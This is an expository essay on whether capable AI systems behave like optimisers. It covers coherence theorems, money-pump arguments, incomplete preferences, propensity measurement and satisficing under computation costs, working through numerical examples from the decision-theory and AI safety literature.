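# Non-optimising behaviour in capable AI systems and how it looks to observers

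## What does it mean to say that an AI system optimises?

In writing about artificial intelligence, an optimiser is a system whose behaviour can be described as choosing, from the options open to it, whatever best serves one fixed objective. Economists have long described consumers and firms this way, and much theoretical work on advanced AI starts from the same description. It is attractive because someone who knows the objective and the options can predict the action without knowing how the system works internally.

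Real systems have limited time, memory and information, and they often depart from the optimal choice. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, or make the same mistake every time. How we define "optimise" affects whether we should expect such departures to shrink as systems become more capable, and how they look to observers.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for each situation. An objective is what the actions are supposed to serve, and a utility function represents it by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since most actions have uncertain results, the standard theory ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

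*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question in which the system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. If utility is the number of dollars, the expected utilities are 10, 15 and 5, and an optimiser takes the chance of $30. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so that utility is, for example, the square root of the dollars, they are 3.16, 2.74 and 0.22, and an optimiser takes the certain $10. If utility is the square of the dollars, which is an unusual preference but one the theory permits, they are 100, 450 and 2,500, and an optimiser takes the chance of $500. Each of the three answers therefore maximises expected utility under some utility function, so a single choice cannot show whether the system optimises.

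### Searching, and behaving as if searching

"Optimise" can refer to an internal process of generating options, estimating what each would lead to, comparing the estimates and keeping the best. It can also refer only to as-if optimisation, which is behaviour that matches an optimiser's, whatever mechanism produces it. There are examples of each without the other in chess software.

Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, looks ahead through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. Its "Skill Level" setting defaults to 20. Below 20, as the user guide *Ubuntu Linux and Chess* explains, the engine does not always play the best move, and at level 0 it often plays a complete blunder, so anyone but a raw beginner should be able to beat it. The engine still searches, but its moves no longer look like attempts to win.

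Google DeepMind built something close to the opposite by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on Stockfish's evaluations and move choices. According to the critical post *Contra "Grandmaster-level chess without search"* (2024), the network takes in a position and learns to output the value of the position, the value of a move (both as a 50-millisecond Stockfish search would estimate them) and a probability for each move, fitted to Stockfish's own choices. A player that uses only the move probabilities maps a position straight to a move without exploring continuations. Stockfish did the searching earlier, and training copied the results into the network. The post disputes how good the resulting chess is, but the example does not depend on the exact rating.

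The as-if sense is enough for many predictions. The post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" in this sense, for behaviour that keeps returning to some target whatever obstacles arise, and makes no claim about inner states. In its example, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but it would be hard to avoid saying so of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

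Anyone making an as-if claim does need to say which situations it covers, though. A post of February 2026, *Chess bots do not have goals*, grants that "trying to win" describes a chess program very well among legal moves, but the description fails outside them. The program does not seek out more games to win more, bait weak opponents into mistakes or react when an opponent moves illegally. Many utility functions agree on the legal moves and differ on everything else, and the post identifies nothing in training that would select the one that extends "winning" to the wider world. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue a goal and are safe because their range of outputs is tiny. The disagreement is partly about words, since the post reserves "goal-oriented" for systems whose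 utility function has a simple description. The substantive question is whether a good fit in a narrow domain predicts behaviour in a broad one, and the chess example by itself gives no reason to think so.

### How the claim becomes empty

The description of a system as an optimiser can also fit too easily. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices obey a few consistency axioms acts as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Agents that violate the axioms are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of individually acceptable trades that end in a sure loss. Some people infer from such results that any sufficiently intelligent system will pursue goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued against this inference with a two-line construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018).

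Take any policy at all. Let h be the complete history of what the system has observed and done so far, and let a be an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, and a policy that acts differently earns less over the same number of steps, so the first policy maximises U. This holds for any policy, including those of a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions (all three are Shah's examples). Each of them maximises expected utility, though it is hard to see any of them as having preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reaches the same conclusion more directly, by noting that whatever an agent has done, some utility function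 rates that exact history above every other.

Whether a utility function can fit an agent's behaviour may depend on whether it assigns utilities to states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, or to whole histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. No utility function over states fits these preferences, because they are circular, but one over histories can, since the traveller may simply like round trips.

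Ngo found that restricting goals to states of the world is too strict in one way and too loose in others. It rules out sensible aims, such as writing a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years, because no snapshot of the world can show whether that has happened. But it allows any behaviour from an agent that is indifferent between all states. Observers also have to guess the agent's beliefs, and strange enough beliefs can justify any action. Strictly speaking, nobody returns to the same state either, since the traveller comes home older and with memories of the trip. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour and that an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness works better. He later added a note that he had lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in the overall argument.

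The claim that a system optimises regains its content once someone specifies which outcomes count and ignores other details, such as sunburn and memories. Three outcomes make three pairs, and there are eight ways to choose one member of each pair. Six of these match a ranking. The other two are cycles, where A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, and no utility function over those outcomes can represent these choices as strict preferences. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns of choice, of which only 3.6 million match a ranking, or roughly one in ten million. Adding the condition that more money is always better would still allow all three answers to the lottery question, but it would rule out taking $100 when $101 is available for the same effort.

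Shah writes that any utility function a system represents explicitly has to be fairly simple, and that simple ones seem particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. Grace's reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), defines "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The word "certain" excludes the twitching robot, provided that the observer names the outcomes before looking at the behaviour.

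*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases a measurement on that proviso. The observer first states a utility function, for instance +1 if a mouse in a grid gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The method then models how an agent with that aim would behave at every level of competence, so that clumsy agents count too, and measures how well these models predict the policy. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can therefore score as high as one that reliably finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. The paper notes that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random policies would distinguish the two. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such behavioural definitions are still too permissive without further qualification, because they risk counting an agent as goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. The 2024 paper has a proposition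 that rules out that case, and the 2025 paper accepts that this may deal with its simplest example, but then alters the example. Stating the utility function therefore solves Shah's problem but still leaves some borderline cases.

### Four ways of departing from the best choice

Once an objective is fixed, we can ask how a system misses it. For example, a purchasing program might be asked to buy the cheapest of four offers for the same part, priced at $100, $101, $104 and $130 including delivery, but buy the one at $104.

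This may be random error. The program buys at $100 on most runs and occasionally does something else, with no pattern. Repeating the run reveals the error, and taking a majority vote over many runs largely removes it.

Buying at $104 may instead be a consistent error. If the program forgets delivery charges and the $104 offer has the lowest sticker price, it will buy at $104 every time, and the repetition will only make it look dependable. Yet the same purchases would be flawless if its objective were the lowest sticker price. The lottery question is ambiguous in the same way, because a system that always takes the sure $10 is either a poor maximiser of dollars or a perfect maximiser of their square root.

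A program that takes the first offer under $105 is satisficing, which means it stops searching once it finds an option that is good enough. This can be reasonable when searching further takes time or effort. The program's choice depends on the order of the offers. If they are listed from cheapest to most expensive, it takes the cheapest, and an observer can't distinguish it from a program that optimises for price.

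Or there may be no stable objective. The program buys the cheapest part when the request mentions a budget and the fastest to arrive (here the $104 one) when it mentions a deadline, and no fixed exchange rate between dollars and days explains both choices. The post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* holds that humans and other animals are like this, though it labels its speculation as low-confidence. It contrasts maximising a single fixed utility function over states with having "values", which are influences on decisions that vary with context. If the same is true of some AI system, "error" is the wrong word for what that system does, since there is no single best action for it to miss. One can always describe such a system as an optimiser by including the context in its utility function, but if the contexts can be arbitrarily fine-grained, this is Shah's construction again.

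### Close in value, far apart in action

The size of a departure from optimising depends on what one measures. To study bias, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that prefers either red or blue and must pick whichever of two pots, one red and one blue, holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

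If the choice between $100 (red) and $101 (blue) is repeated a thousand times, a policy that always takes red differs from the best policy in every round but still collects $100,000 of a possible $101,000, or 99%. A second policy takes blue 999 times, matching the best policy in 99.9% of rounds, but ends with nothing because in the final round it presses a button that forfeits all its winnings.

Agreement counts every departure equally, whereas value weights each departure by its cost. The gap at each step is the value of the best available action minus the value of the chosen action, assuming perfect play from then on. The total shortfall is the sum of these gaps, which is $1,000 for the red-lover (a thousand gaps of $1) and $101,000 for the other policy (a single gap). Someone who assumes the red-lover is an optimiser can forecast its total winnings to within about 1%, but will wrongly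 predict its next move a thousand times in a row.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The red-lover may know that 101 is more than 100, in which case its problem would be one of propensity rather than capability. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. They note that the European Union's AI Code of Practice is among the sources that call for evaluators to consider propensities.

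The two call for different mathematics. In the usual model of a capability, the probability of success on a test item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, and scale the product so that it peaks at 1 in the middle. On their scale of risk aversion the lottery question has limits of −3 and 1. A reckless system overshoots to the $500 gamble and a slightly timid one settles for the sure $10. (Both are wrong only because the question takes dollars as the objective.)

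Romero and colleagues tested the model by prompting language models from six families towards one pole or the other of four traits, then asking them questions easy enough that lack of ability would not interfere. The method detected the shifts, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on others. Propensities and capabilities together also predicted success better than either did alone, although the researchers attribute that gain to the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on benchmarks where half of the questions cannot be answered from the text. The experiment is good evidence that the scale can detect tendencies induced by prompts, but weaker evidence about tendencies that nobody induced. The later battery extends the list to 28 traits, but validation so far covers only its questions. A second model, rating 8,374 items blind, gave exactly the intended range for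 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

What observers can learn about a system also depends on who they are. Users see a handful of outputs, in situations they choose, and seldom learn what the system could have done instead. Evaluators, such as company test teams, government institutes and academic groups, can give a system the same item thousands of times, reorder the options and reword the request. This is how they distinguish random error from consistent error or satisficing. Theorists reason about kinds of agent and often assume far more information than users or evaluators have. For example, Shah's construction requires the entire policy, an action for every possible history, which nobody can write out for a language model.

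## Why expect capable systems to behave like optimisers?

The usual argument is that failing to optimise wastes resources, and that the processes that make systems capable also tend to remove waste. A system whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes spend resources on a series of choices and gain nothing. Its makers, its competitors or the system itself then have a reason to correct the problem. The argument does not depend on how a system works or what its goals are, so people can apply it to AI systems that do not exist yet. Whether it succeeds depends on how many departures from optimising are wasteful, and on whether anyone corrects those that are.

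### Paying to travel in a circle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles. His example, like Ngo's, is a traveller who goes in a circle. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and pays $50 for each taxi ride. If she starts in Berkeley, three rides bring her back there $150 poorer, and she may be ready to go round again.

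This is the simplest kind of money pump. It shows a loss only if she values money consistently and does not enjoy the round trip for its own sake, which is the possibility Ngo raised. It also relies on her not looking ahead. If she knows there will be exactly three offers, she can work out that once in San Jose she would pay to return to Berkeley, so accepting the second ride means ending up back in Berkeley. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, so she stays in San Francisco, having paid $50 for a move she wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that know every offer in advance, but those need further assumptions.

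Yudkowsky's other example, a version of the Allais paradox, involves preferences that many people actually have. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. Let u be the utility of a sum of money, in millions of dollars, with u(0) = 0. Then the two choices require:

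u(1) > 0.9 × u(5)

0.09 × u(5) > 0.10 × u(1)

Dividing the second line by 0.1 gives 0.9 × u(5) > u(1), which contradicts the first. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

Yudkowsky turns the contradiction into a loss with a game that uses a switch and two ten-sided dice, which together give a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, the player wins $1 million on 90 to 99. With the switch at B, the player wins $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the player pays a penny to move it to B. The first die then gives the tens digit. If it is not a 9, the player wins nothing at either setting and has wasted a penny. If it is a 9, A now pays $1 million for certain and B pays $5 million with 90% probability, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. The player would have done better to leave the switch at A, whatever the dice showed.

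### From waste to coherence

Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows:

1. Incoherent preferences correspond to behaviour that leaves an agent clearly worse off, as with the taxis and the switch.
2. Optimisation that is strong and general enough will remove such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If a violation is simple enough for humans to foresee, the agent can foresee and remove it too.
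4. So humans will not be able to name in advance any specific incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent.

This works even if nobody cares about rationality as such. Programmers may object to their system spending money on circular taxi rides, and a training process that rewards money left at the end of a task will favour policies that avoid such rides.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. Suppose someone asks an agent how probable it is that a mathematical statement A is a theorem, and it answers 30%. They then ask how probable it is that A and B are both theorems, where B is a useful step towards proving A. The agent now notices the route to a proof and answers 40%. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, so these answers violate probability theory, but only because the agent hadn't noticed the route when it was first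 asked.

He therefore considers two weaker versions of the conclusion. In the first, agents obey some theory of rationality for reasoners with limited computation, and humans cannot find any departures from it. In the second, agents need not obey any known theory, but humans cannot predict a large violation. He finds the first plausible but says the theory it requires is largely missing, so he recommends basing any practical conclusions on the second.

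Someone trying to predict a system could use a theory of limited rationality to work out what it would do, whereas the claim that violations are unpredictable only gives them a reason not to bet on particular mistakes. How much that claim rules out also depends on what counts as a prediction. If a purchasing program overpays on a random 5% of its orders, nobody can predict which orders, but an auditor can forecast the year's losses quite well. Superhuman Go programs with blind spots that humans can exploit are a more direct test of the claim.

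Yudkowsky also lists several ways the argument could fail. Some incoherence may do no damage, in which case an agent has no reason to spend even a little computing power removing it. A training process might reliably leave a particular form of incoherence in place, and the resulting agent might tolerate it. Some undiscovered alternative may be better than both probability theory and expected utility. Or developers might obtain a powerful system by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power, while preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents. Even if humans can't predict any specific violation of coherence, it doesn't necessarily follow that they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent, though Yudkowsky knows of no relevant case where this would go wrong. He concludes that a safe development method should not depend on advanced agents becoming coherent.

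He treats a system built from known algorithms as an unusual case, but developers build language models partly this way. They apply enormous computing power to fairly standard algorithms, and the finished model normally does not rewrite itself while in use. The match is imperfect because training is a form of optimisation, and developers keep changing their methods when they see failures.

### Does avoiding losses require maximising?

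Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

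In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales examined three claims that would let us draw useful forecasts from money-pump arguments: that only expected utility maximisers can avoid sure losses, that advanced AI will avoid them, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps to predict its behaviour. He rejected all three as stated.

Bales objects to the claim about sure losses because nobody has a money pump for continuity. Consider an AI system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. This breaks continuity, and many people would find it odd, but each penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the system suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that theorists could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption instead of claiming that agents that violate it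 can be exploited.

He disputes the claim that AI will avoid exploitation by pointing out that successful organisations often have exploitable preferences. Suppose a company board must choose between plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which puts it in the same position as the taxi traveller. Many companies let their boards decide by majority despite strong competition, presumably because money pumps seldom arise in practice or because voting has advantages that outweigh them.

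Immunity to money pumps may also be less useful than it appears. To run a money pump, an exploiter must know the system's preferences, own the goods it would trade for and want to take advantage of it. Such an exploiter could instead lie or use superior knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Making a system immune takes effort that developers could spend teaching it about finance, and exact expected utility calculations become infeasible when the possible outcomes are described in enough detail.

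Bales argues persuasively against the claim that advanced AI will never be exploitable. He is less persuasive against the weaker claim that development pushes systems towards being unexploitable, which would be enough for many forecasts. He accepts something like this weaker claim himself, since he thinks AI systems may come to resemble agents that avoid exploitation, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

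His remaining objection, which Shah also raised, is that any behaviour fits some utility function, so forecasters must first make assumptions about the system's utility function and beliefs. Their predictions may then depend mostly on those assumptions. We can predict far more about a trading system's behaviour if we know that its goal is the largest possible profit by December than if we know that it satisfies four axioms.

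### Options that an agent cannot rank

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness forbids such gaps. A gap differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gains an extra dollar. An agent that has to choose may still have preferential gaps, because it may be choosing arbitrarily.

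In the standard money pump for gaps, an agent owns the egg and swaps it for the album, which it may do because it does not prefer the egg. It then swaps the album for the same egg minus one dollar, which it may also do because losing a dollar does not make it prefer the album. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less. But its preferences never forced it to make either swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg refuses the second swap and keeps the album, so it does not lose the dollar.

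The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. But no utility function over the items can represent the agent's preferences. Such a function would have to assign the egg the same value as the album, and the album the same value as the egg minus a dollar, even though the agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar.

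Such an agent might look inconsistent to an observer who sees only the current offer. It refuses to exchange the album for the reduced egg if it previously owned the full egg, but may accept the same exchange if it has owned only the album. The policy requires memory, so a language model that starts a new conversation without a record of earlier trades cannot follow it across conversations.

Part of the resulting dispute was about words. Thornley means that no theorem derives expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of sure losses alone, without a further assumption such as completeness. One commenter replied with a small theorem that if an agent can name a price for switching between any two situations, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls well short of showing that the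 agent maximises expected utility. The commenter had already granted that requiring a price for every switch assumes completeness.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the idea to uncertain settings. Under his rule, an agent sets aside any plans still open to it that its preferences rule out, then chooses any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of its decision problem never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

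A commenter objected that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water. If options the agent had not considered turn up later, it may have to favour one of two things it could not rank. But Petersen shows that when the agent can rank options within groups but not across them, its choice between the best of each group stays arbitrary.

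Both may be right, because they care about different observations. Someone watching a single run sees the mule walk steadily to the hay, just as an optimiser would. Someone who can restart the situation will see it choose water on some runs, and can then add a little hay to see whether the mule now always chooses hay. If it does, the mule was indifferent between the two; otherwise, it has a gap in its preferences.

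The main reply to incompleteness is that it sacrifices gains. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* with two people who share a pizza and accept a different topping only if both prefer it. The relevant utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Suppose that on half of evenings they have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. John vetoes the switch to anchovy and David vetoes the switch to pepperoni, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they promise to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and David's average rises to 2.5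 and John's to 2.

Which promises benefit both David and John depends on how often each chance to switch comes up. If the chance to switch to pepperoni comes three times as often as the chance to switch to anchovy, giving up both vetoes completely would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the agreement. If David gives up his veto with probability one third and John gives his up for certain, David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them, and become utility maximisers when they do.

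Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge some weaknesses in their own argument. David and John ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the agreement. They must also have similar beliefs about future offers, and their bargaining could break down. To address the inconsistency about the future, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could do the planning while the system remains short-sighted.

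The argument also relies on the veto rule, which compares each offer only with what the pair have now. An agent with both sets of utilities that planned ahead by Petersen's rule would not refuse both switches, because David's and John's utilities both rank that plan below accepting both. The agent therefore needs no contract to avoid the wasteful plan, although the rule does not guarantee that both utilities rise. The agent may accept both switches, only the switch to anchovy, which gives David a utility of 3 and John 1, or only the switch to pepperoni, which gives David 1.5 and John 2.5. Each of these three plans matches some complete ranking of the toppings, so someone who watched the agent carry out one could not tell whether it had filled the gaps in its preferences or had just planned well.

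Incomplete preferences have another strange consequence when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose option X is worth 4 to David and 0 to John, Y is worth 0 to David and 4 to John, and Z is worth 1 to each. Both would rather toss a coin between X and Y, which is worth 2 on average to each of them, than take Z. As a pair, they therefore prefer the coin toss to Z, but they prefer neither of its possible results to Z because they disagree about each one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a general conflict between the independence axiom and a principle that forbids this pattern, for agents with sufficiently rich incomplete preferences. The pattern involves no sure loss, so a process that only removes sure losses could leave it in place.

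Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* considers completeness reasonable and asks for a sensible example of an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacks complete preferences. Financial markets are one candidate. Wentworth and Lorell report that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. They reply that if the economists are right, somebody should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

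### How strong is the pressure?

Grace argues more modestly that incoherence creates an incentive to become more coherent, and that systems that respond to this incentive will probably become more goal-directed. In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access only and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the assistant prefers better memberships and more money for its user, it has a reason to change.

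Grace expects that such a change would leave the assistant much as it was, with fewer conflicts, rather than give it a bizarre goal that happens to justify the purchases. This seems right for small corrections. It also explains why an observer can't remove the pressure by inventing a utility function afterwards, since the pressure depends on what the system or its makers actually want.

She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, but that engineers can change computers much faster than evolution changes people. She says the pressure might act in three ways: agents reform themselves, the processes that create them favour coherence, or coherent agents defeat incoherent ones.

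Self-reform is probably the weakest route at present. According to AI Impacts, an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than decide that losing money is fine because each trade was good. A language model with a record of its purchases can often notice that it has paid to end up back where it started. But it normally cannot change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. It can write itself a note or follow a corrected instruction, which may fix the current task without affecting the next one.

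This could change if AI systems take over more of the design of their successors, but Bales doubts that they would necessarily choose coherence. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might, for instance, prefer A to C. It would then spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* similarly expects agents to settle conflicts among the things they care about without wanting to become maximisers of a single function, because becoming one would go against their existing preferences.

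Selection by makers is the strongest route today, but its effect depends on the kind of training. Language models first learn to predict text written by people, many of whom contradict each other and themselves. This stage rewards accurate prediction, so it rewards models for reproducing that inconsistency. One commenter on the same post argues that the model is still coherent as a predictor. That may be true, but it does not give the model's characters one consistent set of preferences about the world.

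Developers then often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to give each answer a score r. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers X to Y at σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ is the logistic function. Because every answer gets a single number, the scores form a complete and transitive ranking. If people split evenly between the egg and the album, both get the same score. If they also prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, the formula predicts that most will prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, even if people would actually still split evenly between those two.

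*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises alignment data because people must generally pick one answer and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Being forced to choose can also make a fully rational person appear to reason imperfectly. This part of training therefore pushes towards complete preferences, but partly because the method cannot record anything else. The language model trained on the scores may still choose inconsistently, because it learns only an approximation of them.

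Reinforcement learning that rewards success on practical tasks is closest to what Yudkowsky describes. If developers train an AI travel agent on thousands of trips and reward it for staying under budget, it should soon stop buying circular taxi rides. Training strongly discourages losses that occur often and reduce the reward, but only weakly discourages inconsistencies that don't affect the reward or that arise in situations it never covers. We should therefore expect systems to be more coherent within familiar tasks than between them.

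Developers may also want a coherent system that values more than the final state of the world. The May 2026 post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* gives the example of a trading system that copies a profit-maximising trader unless the trader would do something illegal, in which case it makes no trade. This policy is coherent because a utility function can include the system's own actions. It may be harder to train, since profits arrive daily and court judgments take far longer. The post suggests training a profit maximiser first and then a second system to imitate only its acceptable actions, which by a very rough estimate would double the cost of training. According to the post, developers will probably accept some extra cost because customers do not want systems that break rules, but a race to build more powerful AI could change their minds.

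Competition between agents is harder to assess. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. A steadier rival should do better if the companies are otherwise alike, but they rarely are. Customers and developers currently decide which AI systems survive, and they care about price, speed and accuracy as well as consistency. If a system wastes 1% of its spending on inconsistent choices, few customers will notice when its rivals cost 20% more, but a trading firm with a 1% profit margin would probably replace it.

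## What do limits on computation do to optimising behaviour?

Correcting a mistake can waste more than the mistake itself does. If a purchasing program spends two dollars of computing time to save its user one dollar, the user loses a dollar overall. A system with limited time and computing power should therefore leave some of its mistakes uncorrected, which makes it harder for an observer to tell whether a given mistake is a failure to optimise or a result of optimising under a limit.

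### Taking the first option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that standard theory assumes people can attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and often know the probability of each. He found no evidence that people make these calculations in complex choices. He suggested that they often stop at the first satisfactory option, a behaviour he named satisficing the following year. The threshold for a satisfactory option, or aspiration level, rises when such options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

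Simon tried the idea on chess. From a mid-game position, eight moves by each player give about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Instead of examining them all, a player can pick a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if any reply prevents this. Simon worked through two positions roughly in this way and had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each.

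A chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for another. Simon noted that this makes the move hard to predict when several would work, because we have no theory of the order in which players examine moves. Observers have the same difficulty predicting which offer the purchasing program will accept, since it takes the first one under $105.

Satisficing also predicts very little until someone says where the aspiration level comes from. In some problems we can calculate it.

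### When stopping early is optimal

Suppose a program searches through options whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each look costs 0.02, and the program can stop at any time and keep the best option it has seen. If that option is worth r, the next one beats it with probability 1 − r, and does so by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore:

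(1 − r)²/2

This equals the cost of 0.02 when r is 0.8, so the best rule is to accept the first option above 0.8. One option in five qualifies, so the program takes five looks on average and spends 0.1 on them. The options it accepts average 0.9, which leaves 0.8. Other rules do worse:

| Rule | Average looks | Average value found | Value minus cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take the first option | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
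| Accept anything above 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Accept anything above 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accept anything above 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Look at six, take the best | 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

If each look deducts only 0.005 from the program's score, the best threshold rises to 0.9, and the program takes ten looks and scores 0.9 on average after deductions. A smaller deduction for computation brings the program closer to the ideal of always finding an option worth 1, but slowly. The distance between the threshold and 1 is the square root of twice the deduction, so the deduction has to fall a hundredfold for the distance to fall tenfold.

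Suppose again that each look deducts 0.02 from the payoff. There are 100 options, and the program takes the third, which is worth 0.83. This looks like satisficing to an observer who ignores the deductions, because the best of 100 such options is worth about 0.99 on average. But examining all 100 would deduct 2, which is more than any option is worth, and an observer who knows about the deductions sees exact optimisation.

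An observer who doesn't know the cost of each look can't tell from the threshold alone whether a program is optimising, because every threshold between 0 and 1 is optimal at some cost. Accepting anything above 0.5, for example, is optimal if each look costs 0.125. The observer can learn more by changing the range of values. If the values now range from 0 to 2 and looks still cost 0.02, an optimiser raises its threshold from 0.8 to about 1.72 and searches for longer. A program with a fixed habit keeps accepting anything above 0.8, and one that always sets its threshold at 80% of the maximum moves to 1.6.

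Simon worked out a similar case, in which someone selling a house sets a lowest acceptable price each day. The best price equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and continuing to choose prices optimally, which is why 0.8 is both the threshold in the search problem and the program's net return. But to calculate this price, the seller needs almost complete information about future offers. Simon thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust until they accept one, without calculating any probabilities.

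His central argument was that agents generally do not know how much computation a search will take or what they will gain from it. The threshold of 0.8 is optimal for a program that already has it. A program that had to work out the threshold would need more computation to do so, and deciding how much was worthwhile would also take computation.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

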